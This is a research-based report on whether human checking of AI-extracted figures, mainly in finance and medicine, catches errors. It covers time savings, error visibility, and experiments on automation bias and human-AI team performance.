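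Smaller studies mostly point in the same direction. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks, half of them with suggestions from the AI model LEADS. They got 85% right with the suggestions and 80% without. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* also had two participants, who each extracted data from five studies by hand and verified an AI system's extractions for five others. The AI-assisted approach again did better. With two people in each study, though, one person's habits could change the result considerably.

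Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested 13 clinical trial coordinators, whose work includes reading long trial plans and recording their requirements. Each coordinator filled in one spreadsheet from scratch and corrected another filled in by the AI, with the order and documents assigned at random. By their own timing, the coordinators finished the AI-assisted task at least 40% faster, and they found it less demanding and strongly preferred it. The paper also describes their AI-assisted extraction as more accurate, but its authors work for the company that makes the tool.

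The AI drafts in that experiment were poor. The version of the system that produced them scored 69.6% against the reference answers, while a later version scored 87.8%. Even a draft with many gaps and errors can therefore save time, perhaps because it gives the reviewer a structure to work from, so a company can't treat time saved as a sign that the suggestions are good.

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in Japan, found a smaller effect. Five experienced reviewers completed 20 tasks on articles about mpox, and had summaries from OpenAI's o3 for nine of the tasks. After adjusting for differences among reviewers and among articles, the trial estimated a saving of 7.9 minutes per article, with a plausible range from 17.3 minutes saved to 1.5 minutes lost. The AI helped only with the summary,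 and the reviewers still had to assess each article and propose a clinical action.

Accuracy was 100% with and without the AI. This is weak evidence about numerical errors, because the assessor judged whether each summary had the right meaning. Since everyone got full marks, the test also can't show whether AI assistance makes people more or less accurate.

The time savings in these and similar studies vary widely.

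| Study | By hand | AI plus human check | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishikane and colleagues | 34.5 minutes an article | 27.5 minutes | 20% |
| *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* | 113.9 seconds a task | 83.3 seconds | 27% |

Two other evaluations report larger time savings. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, extraction with human review took just under 14 minutes a study, 22 minutes (about 60%) less than extraction by hand. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, the time fell 73%, from about 240 minutes an article to 64.5. Some of the variation is probably due to the number of items to extract. Some could also be due to how carefully people checked, since a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it will save the most time.

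In both evaluations, checking took up nearly all the time that remained. The customised ChatGPT took 26.6 seconds to extract the data from a study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 4.5 minutes an article, which leaves 60 minutes for the human check. Claude's unchecked output was already fairly accurate. It found 96.6% of the values it should have found, and 98.2% of the values it extracted were right. An hour of checking could well be worthwhile for a medical review, where a wrong number may affect treatment, but it might not be for a pile of low-value receipts with similar error rates.

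*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the protocol for a larger planned comparison, on 100 medical trials, using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In both processes a second person will verify the data, which makes the comparison fairer, and the researchers will grade errors as inconsequential, minor or major. But they will only look for errors where the two processes disagree. If the model and the human extractor both take a number from the same wrong row, and neither verifier notices, the mistake will not appear in the results.

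### How much time do finance teams spend checking?

A survey commissioned by the finance software vendor Datarails is the most direct recent evidence on the amount of checking in finance. Global Surveyz Research questioned 270 finance chiefs and other finance leaders for it in July 2026. All worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees and $100 million in annual revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List*. About 96% said they spent at least a tenth of their working time verifying or correcting AI output, and ITPro reports that 8% spent more than half.

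Senior staff made these estimates, which cover every kind of AI output, including written reports and analysis. Datarails also has a reason to draw attention to the problem, because it presented the results alongside a new category of product, the "finance operating system", which a third of respondents were looking to implement.

One result suggests why the time needed for a check varies so much between companies. Among leaders whose data was spread across disconnected systems, 76% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on verification. A reviewer who has to open another system to find the source document will take longer over each figure than one who sees the figure and its source side by side, so checking the same AI system's output could be worthwhile at one company and too slow to be worthwhile at another.

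The survey's average for finance teams, 26% of the working week, is more than 10 hours out of 40, about three times the 3.5 hours of data entry that extensive AI users saved in Choi and Xie's study. Subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong because the study covered smaller firms and a narrower set of tasks. Still, a company that counts only the hours its software saves will overstate the benefit.

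Whether 10 hours of checking a week is too much depends on the errors it prevents. At $40 an hour, the checking costs about $416 per person per week. Catching one $5,000 error every 12 weeks that would otherwise have gone through roughly covers that cost.

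## Which errors do reviewers catch, and which do they miss?

Reviewers sometimes catch small errors, such as two swapped digits, but miss large ones that the software presents with confidence. This is a common worry about human review, but an error's size, its visibility and the software's apparent confidence can vary separately. How much each one matters depends on what the reviewer can see and already knows.

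### Size, visibility and confidence

Error size is how far the suggested figure is from the true one. Visibility is how clearly the error shows when a reviewer compares the suggestion with the right place in the source. Apparent confidence is how reliable the suggestion seems, judging by the software's confidence score or the lack of a warning.

In the example accounts, this year's revenue is 4,812 in thousands of dollars, and last year's is 4,530. Three possible errors compare as follows.

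| Suggested revenue | Error size | Compared with the right cell on the page | Compared with last year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,821,000 | 0.2% too high | Two digits have changed places | Looks normal |
| $4,530,000 | 5.9% too low | A different number, which appears one column away | Identical |
| $4,812 | 1,000 times too low | Every digit matches | Far too small |

In this example, the smallest error is the easiest to see on the page and the largest is the hardest, but larger errors are not always harder to see. If the software read 4,812 as 9,812, revenue would more than double, and the wrong digit would be as easy to see as the swapped ones. If last year's revenue had been 4,809 instead of 4,530, taking it from the wrong column would cause an error of less than 0.1%, but the error would be no easier to spot.

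Errors are often both large and hidden, as when the software misreads a unit. Some confidence scores make this worse. A score that depends on whether the suggested digits occur in the document will be low for 4,821, which is not on the page, and can be high for 4,530 and 4,812, which both are. The software would then warn the reviewer only about 4,821, the smallest of the three errors.

### Three ways to notice an error

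A reviewer can notice an error by comparing the extracted figure with the source, comparing it with what they expected, or knowing the rule that defines it.

Comparing a suggestion with the source requires no knowledge of the company. It works best if the reviewer finds the revenue row and this year's column, reads 4,812, and only then looks at the suggestion. This exposes both wrong suggestions, 4,821 and 4,530. A reviewer who starts from the suggestion and searches the page for it will still catch 4,821, because it isn't there, but will find 4,530 one column to the right and may confirm it.

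A reviewer can compare a figure with an expectation without opening the document, by remembering last year's revenue or knowing roughly how big the company is. However, this catches only errors larger than the normal variation. If the company's revenue often rises or falls by 10%, both $4,821,000 and $4,530,000 look reasonable. Last year's figure may look especially reasonable, since the reviewer's expectation probably came from it. The reviewer would need last year's figure at hand to notice that revenue has supposedly stayed the same to the last thousand dollars. A revenue of $4,812 should look absurd for a company applying for a business loan, unless the screen shows the digits without a unit.

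Reviewers need to know a field's definition when the source contains several figures that could fit it. OCBC's extraction system, for example, defines "dividend" as dividends paid, not dividends declared. A reviewer who doesn't know this may find a line for declared dividends, see that the digits match, and confirm the figure. Reading the line more carefully won't reveal the error, and neither will knowing the figure's usual size if the two amounts are similar. Catching scale errors also requires knowing a rule, although a simpler one. The reviewer has to know that the database stores amounts in single dollars and has to look for the heading that gives the source's unit.

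The common worry that reviewers catch small errors but miss large ones is justified when the reviewer can see the source and the large error comes from misinterpreting it. Reviewers without the source should instead catch large errors and miss small ones, because only large deviations will look odd. There is experimental evidence for both situations.

### With the source on the screen

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues is the closest test of the first situation. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people do short research tasks for pay, and showed each person ten tables from company reports, with one suggested figure per table to judge. They based the planted errors on mistakes language models had made in earlier work on emissions reports.

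Participants first saw three screens of instructions and two examples. The rules for a valid figure stayed at the bottom of every screen. For example, a figure had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The researchers used the first three tables to influence participants' impressions of the AI. They scored only the other seven, in which four of the AI's suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

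| Kind of error | Share caught | What the reviewer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | Compare the digits |
| Right digits from the wrong year or scope | About 77% | Find the correct cell |
| Figure that breaks the definition rules | 31% | Understand and apply the rules |

A number from the wrong cell was only slightly harder to catch than one with wrong digits, though the difference was statistically significant. So people can often catch a wrong figure even when it appears elsewhere in the table. But the question in this experiment specified the year and the scope, so participants knew exactly where to look. A reviewer who sees only "emissions: 869" would have less help finding the right cell.

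Detection dropped sharply only when participants needed to understand the rules, even though the rules were on the screen. Results for another table, from BlackBerry's report, suggest that inattention was not the main reason. The suggested figure was correct, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Doing so required distinguishing two ways of measuring Scope 2 emissions. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local electricity grid, while the market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company chose to buy.

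On the BlackBerry table, about 79% of participants rejected the correct figure. Accepting every suggestion without reading it would have given the right answer, and guessing at random would have had a 50% chance, so most participants had probably looked at the table and chosen a different number. A reviewer who misunderstands a definition can accept wrong figures and reject correct ones, and asking that person to be more careful may not help.

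Specialists also find these definitions difficult. LMU's *AI and climate change* describes how sustainable finance experts worked in several stages to build what appears to be the dataset behind the experiment. Malte Schierholz, one of the researchers, says the task "first sounded straightforward" but proved surprisingly complex.

Beck and colleagues did not vary error size separately or show confidence scores, so these results concern visibility and knowledge. In their teaching slides *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) illustrate the experiment with a suggestion of 523 where the table gives 533, an error of 1.9%. In the experiment's version of the same table, the previous year's figure is 869, so a suggestion that used it would be 63% too high. The slide may be only an illustration, but if errors like these were typical, a wrong year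 caused a much larger error than a wrong digit and was almost as easy to catch.

The experiment also had no separate category for scale errors, so it does not show how often a reviewer with the source in view would accept 4,812 as single dollars. To notice this error, a reviewer has to connect a heading to a number and know which unit the database expects, so the detection rate could be closer to 31% than to 77%. But an accountant who reads "in thousands" every day might do much better.

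The value of review depends heavily on whether an interpretation error is a wrong column or a wrong definition. In the invented batch of 10,000 figures, review saved about $49,000 before the cost of the checks. With Beck and colleagues' rates for wrong digits and broken rules, it would save about $51,000. If all 30 interpretation errors were figures from the wrong year and reviewers caught 77% of them, it would save about $120,000. A company that records all interpretation errors as one type could therefore get its estimate badly wrong.

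### How much weight can these rates bear?

The 82%, 77% and 31% rates may each depend largely on one table, because the scored tables included only four wrong suggestions and four kinds of error (counting wrong year and wrong scope separately). The table with the rule-breaking figure may have been confusing in other ways, and the rate might have been much higher with an easier table. Accuracy was far lower on two tables, from BlackBerry and JetBlue, than on the rest, which Beck and colleagues attribute to the difficulty or ambiguity of those tables.

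The participants were also crowdworkers, not accountants, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they probably lacked the knowledge the BlackBerry table required. People who prepare emissions reports for a living would presumably catch more of the rule-breaking figures, but they might not be much better at noticing a wrong digit, which requires attention more than expertise. The difference between the catch rates for the two kinds of error could therefore be smaller in a finance department.

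More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, whereas good software gets perhaps a few in a hundred wrong on clean documents. Participants who expected frequent errors may have checked more carefully than a clerk would. The experiment also had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the misses the suggestions caused.

### What made participants reject more suggestions?

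Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task, including whether participants who rejected a suggestion had to type the correct value. Participants who had to type it accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones.

The preprint is inconsistent about the effect on accuracy. One passage reports 68% accuracy with the extra step and 66% without it, a statistically significant difference. Another reports no change after adjusting for participants' age, sex and other characteristics. In the abstract of the journal version, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, Beck and colleagues repeat that participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, but do not mention a change in overall accuracy. The more reliable finding is that the extra work made people less willing to reject suggestions. That is a disadvantage for a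 company that mainly wants to stop errors, whatever the effect on overall accuracy.

The second feature, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, had no clear effect on how participants handled the next seven. Participants may already have had firm opinions about AI, or may have judged each table afresh. The third feature was a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants, on top of a payment of £1.95. It did not improve accuracy. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, but the researchers also suggest that people were already trying hard and that the difficulty of the task limited them.

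Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, some had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. People with less favourable attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. More than half had not taken the survey, and they performed much like those who liked AI more. A company that picks reviewers without asking about their attitudes might get similar results, at least if its staff resemble these crowdworkers.

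The sceptics' higher accuracy may not carry over to ordinary financial work, because rejecting suggestions improves accuracy more when over half of them are wrong. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of correct figures, while a more sceptical colleague catches 70% and rejects 20%. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, the sceptic is slightly more accurate, at 74% compared with 73%. With 50 wrong suggestions out of 1,000, the sceptic's accuracy is 79.5% and the other reviewer's is 88.5%. The sceptic catches five more errors but also rejects 95 more correct figures. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do and how quickly someone can resolve a false alarm.

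Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, and almost the same time on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). The slowest participants did catch more errors once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, but they also rejected more correct figures. A manager could use timing records to find someone who approves each invoice in two seconds, but not to tell which of the figures that took a minute were wrong.

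### Without a source to look at

Many people who approve financial figures never see the original document. A manager may see only a ledger total, and a credit analyst may see only a completed template, so they have to rely mainly on whether the number looks right.

*When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) studied this kind of judgement in university students using an on-screen calculator that gave wrong answers to certain problems. The experiments did not involve AI, and the students had no source to check, so they could only judge whether the answer made sense or do the calculation another way. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the calculation or gave the right answer despite the calculator.

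In the first study, the calculator added 15% to two answers. In the second, it added 120%.

| Problem | True answer | Calculator's answer | Suspicious users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in 1994 of someone born in 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| Same | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| $6,766 in tuition divided by 12 credit hours | $563.83 | $648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| Same | $563.83 | About $1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |

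The larger error was easier to notice here, contrary to the common worry about review, but 85% of users still showed no suspicion when the calculator more than doubled the tuition cost. In pilot tests with errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120%, only the 120% error raised suspicion substantially.

The wording of the problem helps explain why. Half of the students saw problems in a realistic setting, such as a grandmother's age, and half saw plain arithmetic, such as 1,994 minus 1,942. In the second study, the realistic version produced much more suspicion. Comparing the studies, the researchers found that the larger error did not significantly increase suspicion among students who saw only the arithmetic. Almost everyone knows that a grandmother is unlikely to be 114, but 114 is not a strange result for a subtraction. Fewer people know what a credit hour should cost, which may be one reason students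 noticed the tuition error less often, though LaCour and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder calculation.

This has a fairly direct parallel in accounts. An error of 15% would raise the example company's revenue from $4,812,000 to about $5,534,000. That could easily change a lender's decision, but an analyst who saw only the higher figure would probably notice nothing odd. The analyst would be more likely to catch the error if the screen also showed the company's name, its earlier revenue and the unit.

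The second study also included answers that broke a rule of arithmetic. The calculator gave −63 for −9 × −7, and 42 of 72 users (58%) showed suspicion. It gave 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, although multiplying two positive numbers below 1 can't give more than 1, and only 26 of 99 (26%) showed suspicion. Most students have learned both rules, so knowing a rule didn't guarantee applying it to an answer already on the screen. Reviewers may therefore miss a lost minus sign, because the size of the figure still looks plausible.

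A third study offered the best performers a chance to win a $5 gift card. Its students scored higher on numeracy tests than those in the earlier studies, but they were no more suspicious of the calculator than those in the second study. Suspicion was shown by 53 of 96 users (55%) on the age problem and 28 of 94 (30%) on the tuition problem. In all three studies, students with better numeracy were more likely to notice the errors.

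The students given the 15% error and those given the 120% error came from different studies at different universities, so some of the difference could be due to the students. The measure would also miss someone who felt uneasy about an answer but did nothing. However, a reviewer who feels uneasy about a figure but approves it anyway doesn't prevent the error.

### Does it help to expect errors?

Business data contained errors before AI systems began to extract it. *Incentives, Base Rate Expectations, and False Alarms* (Klein, 2001) cites estimates that between 1% and 10% of the items in organisations' databases are inaccurate. It also cites several studies that were critical of people's ability to find these errors. One of them, Ricketts (1990), is titled "Powers-of-Ten Information Biases", which suggests that it dealt with scale errors.

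Klein summarises two experiments in which participants used data with planted errors to calculate employees' pension benefits. Like analysts, they had to use the figures as well as check them. In the first experiment, every group had a chance to win $100. The researchers told some groups that they could improve their chances mainly by finding errors, and others that they could do so mainly by calculating the pensions correctly. These instructions affected how many errors people found. The share of correct values that people questioned was 3% when they were told that false alarms would count against them and 5% when they were not, but that difference could have been chance.

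The rewards in Klein's experiment changed how many errors people found, unlike the bonuses offered by Beck and colleagues and LaCour and colleagues. One likely reason is that Klein's experiment rewarded some participants specifically for finding errors, whereas the other two rewarded good performance in general. If a finance department measures its staff by the number of invoices they process, they might catch fewer errors.

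In the second experiment, some participants first worked through data in which 30% of the values were wrong, while others worked through data in which only 4% were. This experience affected both how many errors they found in the main task and how many correct values they questioned. People who had seen few errors and could win a prize for finding them questioned more than seven correct values on average, while every other group averaged fewer than one. Rewarding detection when errors are rare can therefore lead people to question more correct values, perhaps because they start to see problems in values that are merely unusual.

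*User Detection of Errors in Data* (Klein, 1998) reports interviews with 25 actuaries, municipal bond analysts, inventory managers and consumer product managers. The error rate they expected, based on years of experience, was related to how well they said they detected errors. Klein takes this and a laboratory experiment as evidence that finding errors makes people better at finding more. Self-reports are weak evidence, though, because people can't report the errors they missed.

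Klein presents these results by incentive and expected error rate, not by error size. They don't show whether actuaries were better at finding material errors than trivial ones, even though actuaries presumably care much more about errors that change a pension.

If reviewers get better at detecting errors by encountering them, more accurate software could make them worse at it. A clerk who corrects one figure in a thousand gets less practice, and has less reason to keep looking, than one who corrects one in ten. The formula for the value of review treats the detection rate as fixed, but that rate may fall as the software becomes more accurate. Beck and colleagues found no such effect from three early suggestions, but Klein's participants worked through a whole dataset first, and accountants may use the same software for years.

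### When an error only seems obvious

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps officials in Portugal check claims for home energy improvements, such as solar panels. It processed about 80,000 applications, with an average of eleven documents each. GPT-4o extracts invoice values, names and other details, and the system compares them with what the applicant reported. It marks matching items as needing no verification and flags the rest for the reviewer to check manually.

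To test the system, the researchers examined about 7,000 checks from 200 applications and judged 88% of the checks accurate. Most of the rest were errors they thought a reviewer would recognise immediately, such as misspellings, wrong capital letters and false alerts. More serious cases, in which the system overlooked a real discrepancy or couldn't read a file properly, were rare.

Marques and colleagues also concluded that reviewers could skip manual validation for about 76% of the checks. This figure includes results with errors that the researchers themselves judged obvious, such as a misplaced digit, but they did not measure how many of these errors reviewers caught. In Beck and colleagues' study, 18% of participants missed the wrong digit even though they had the table in front of them and only had to check one figure. A misplaced digit can also change an invoice amount considerably,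 so it may belong in a different category from a wrong capital letter.

When this system overlooks a discrepancy, reviewers are less likely to catch it than its visibility would suggest. An invoice total that differs from the amount claimed may be easy to see with both documents open, but the system has indicated that the reviewer doesn't need to check them. Whether the reviewer catches the error then depends more on how confident the software seems than on how large or visible the error is.

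The reviewers' opinions of the system depended on the errors they noticed. Some lost confidence in it after seeing mistakes, although these were typically minor errors or false alerts. The same reviewers might have trusted the system more if it had made fewer obvious mistakes and more hidden ones.

The share of applicants who appealed against a decision fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the system came into use. Marques and colleagues suggest that reviewers were making fewer mistakes. That may be right, but appeals mostly reveal mistakes that hurt the applicant. An applicant who was overpaid because of a misread invoice would have little reason to appeal.

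## Does seeing a machine's suggestion make reviewers less careful?

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, everyone saw a suggestion, so the results can't separate errors caused by the suggestions from errors people would have made without them.

Researchers in other fields, mainly medicine, have run experiments that come closer to separating them. People often do much worse on a case when the machine gives them a wrong answer. On average, though, people with AI do better than people without it, because most of the machine's answers are right.

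### What is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence calls for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found two forms of it in people using automated systems that did not involve AI. People overlooked problems the system failed to flag (errors of omission) and acted on its incorrect advice (errors of commission). For example, a pilot might miss a fuel leak because no warning light came on, or shut down a healthy engine because of a false alarm.

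Someone reviewing figures can make errors of both omission and commission. If the software highlights three doubtful fields on an invoice and the reviewer checks only those, missing a wrong amount in a fourth field is an error of omission. If the software suggests last year's revenue of $4,530,000, the reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting it even though this year's column is in view.

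Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s by studying automated cockpits. Raja Parasuraman wrote about the related problem of complacency, with Victor Riley in 1997 and Dietrich Manzey in 2010. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises their work as showing that people monitoring a very reliable system check it less as its failure rate drops.

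The early systems followed fixed rules, while AI systems adapt to new inputs and often imitate expert reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, the psychologist Brooke Macnamara suggests that this difference may make people especially susceptible to bias from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, raises a similar concern that fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than an answer deserves, but it found no studies that tested this directly. The concern may matter less for extracted figures because they appear as numbers in a box, without persuasive prose.

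### How can a study show it?

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to compare reviewers with people who saw no suggestion. Suppose the software mistakenly suggests last year's revenue, and 30 out of 100 reviewers accept it. If 5 out of 100 clerks typing into a blank field make the same mistake, the suggestion caused about 25 of the 30 errors. If 28 of the clerks make it, the suggestion caused only about 2.

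Many studies compare people's performance with correct and wrong suggestions, rather than with wrong suggestions and none. This shows that suggestions affect people, but it can exaggerate the harm from wrong ones, because the difference also includes any benefit from correct ones. For example, if reviewers get 90% of figures right with correct suggestions, 60% with wrong ones and 80% with none, the wrong suggestions lower their accuracy by 20 percentage points, not 30.

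Researchers can also ask people for an answer first, then show them the machine's answer and count how many switch. A switch is clear evidence that the advice changed someone's mind. However, this method probably understates how much the advice sways invoice reviewers, who have no earlier answer to defend.

### What happened when doctors received wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

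| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The same radiologists saw both correct and wrong suggestions, so differences in skill between groups can't explain the drop in accuracy. Difficulty alone could explain it only if the images with wrong suggestions were far harder than the rest.

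A randomised trial in Pakistan found a smaller effect with a language model. The trial, reported in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had 44 doctors each diagnose six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half had access to the original recommendations, and the other half to versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

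Doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. The course did not prevent this loss. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

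The trial also had no unaided group, so some of the difference could come from good advice. A separate trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that misplaced trust was part of the problem in this kind of task. In it, 72 doctors used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases, and those who also saw cues about its reliability scored 7.6 percentage points higher. If the cases had just been too hard, the cues would probably have helped less.

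In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists in the United States diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without help, and others saw GPT-4's diagnoses, including any that were wrong. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation were 5 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group, a difference that could have been due to chance. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the unaided group.

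Even so, radiologists often repeated the model's mistakes. When its diagnosis was wrong, those who saw it with little or no explanation gave the same wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases. Of those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, 63% to 80% gave the wrong one at the top. These percentages include radiologists who would have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided. Still, such a large difference between formats is hard to explain unless the advice influenced the radiologists.

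A suggestion may influence reviewers even when it doesn't come from a machine. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the medical advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate under either label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). A reviewer might therefore be just as likely to accept a wrong figure typed by a colleague.

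### Are people with AI better than AI alone?

A company deciding whether to add a human check also needs to know how people with AI compare with AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does when confirming a suggested figure.

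People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, the people or the AI. Both results can hold at once, as a hypothetical batch of 1,000 figures shows.

Suppose a clerk working alone gets 900 of 1,000 figures right, while the software gets 950 right. If the 50 figures the software gets wrong are no harder for the clerk than the rest, the clerk alone would get about 45 of them right. When the clerk sees the software's suggestions, they keep 912 of the 950 correct ones and fix 20 of the 50 wrong ones, so 932 figures end up right. That is better than the clerk alone but worse than the software alone. The clerk also does much worse on the 50 figures where a check could help, getting 20 right instead of about 45.

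Whether the combination did better than both depended mainly on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, working together improved on both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination was 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One experiment used the same set-up for different tasks, with these results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
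| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If this holds for financial documents, reviewers who know the field definitions should improve the software's results, while others may make them worse.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might suggest that the problem was fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern in 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

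The comparison with AI alone used only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects. AI agents found the papers and extracted the statistics, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. They acknowledge that the agents could have extracted incorrect numbers, which is also a risk in the workflows the review studies.

Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) that most experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only ten included feedback on the right answer after each case. With feedback, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations. Without it, they did 0.17 standard deviations worse. Neither result is clearly different from zero, and no study varied feedback at random, so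 the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Invoice reviewers probably resemble the participants who had no feedback, since they may never hear about most of their mistakes.

### What is the evidence from finance?

Three studies have examined how finance professionals respond to output from AI or algorithms. All three concern judgements, such as what a patent is worth, rather than reading a printed figure.

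*Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (AI Hub for Business, 2026) describes a study in which Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie asked 115 financial executives to value a patent owned by an invented company. The executives saw an auditor's estimate and decided how far to move the company's own valuation towards it. The researchers told some executives that the estimate came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. They also varied whether the company used AI in its financial reporting.

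At companies that used AI, executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when they thought it came from an AI system. This changed the patent's value by $1,045,391. At companies that relied on people, executives rated the AI estimate about as reasonable as a human one.

The study doesn't show whether the executives were right to accept more of the adjustment. The file doesn't include the true value of any patent, so accepting more could have made the valuation better or worse. AI Hub for Business presents the finding as good news for auditors who want to use AI, because clients will act on the results.

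A loan eventually has a clearer outcome, because the borrower either repays or defaults. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu describes a field experiment with loan officers who used a highly accurate algorithm. Accepting its recommendation was usually the right choice, and officers who overrode it too often made worse decisions. Officers improved on the algorithm when they overrode it only in cases where the factors behind its recommendation seemed to contradict each other.

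Showing officers these factors made their disagreements more accurate, though not much more frequent. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu gives no figures in the interview, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied advice on investing in personal loans at a large German savings bank. A model produced the advice, and bankers could change it before it reached customers. The bankers changed the type of advice significantly, but its average quality did not measurably fall. This is a modest result for a process that takes up bankers' time.

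Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker had been involved, especially for riskier loans. A follow-up experiment suggested that they did so out of emotional trust, not because they believed the banker had improved the advice. Customers benefited because the advice was good, but in other cases the same trust could make a human check misleading. If a lender relies more on a figure because someone approved it, and the approval did not make it more accurate, an error could do more damage than it would have without the check.

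Reading a figure differs from all these tasks because a reviewer can usually find the correct answer in the source. Choosing a ledger category, as the accountants in Choi and Xie's study did, requires more judgement. Reviewers reading figures should therefore find it easier to resist a wrong suggestion than the radiologists did. The main danger is that they won't look at the source, or will look only for the suggested digits.

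### Why do people check less?

The harder an AI's output is to verify, the more likely people are to defer to it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. In accounting, reviewers may therefore check a figure less carefully if the source document is in another system or the unit is 40 pages away from the table. These figures may also be the hardest for the software to extract.

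In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Time pressure seemed to make these new errors larger, but it did not make them more common.

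The harmful changes made up about 7% of the 560 assessments, but that total includes assessments in which the AI was right. The share of wrong suggestions that changed someone's mind must have been higher, so the 7% can't be compared directly with the much higher rates in the mammogram study.

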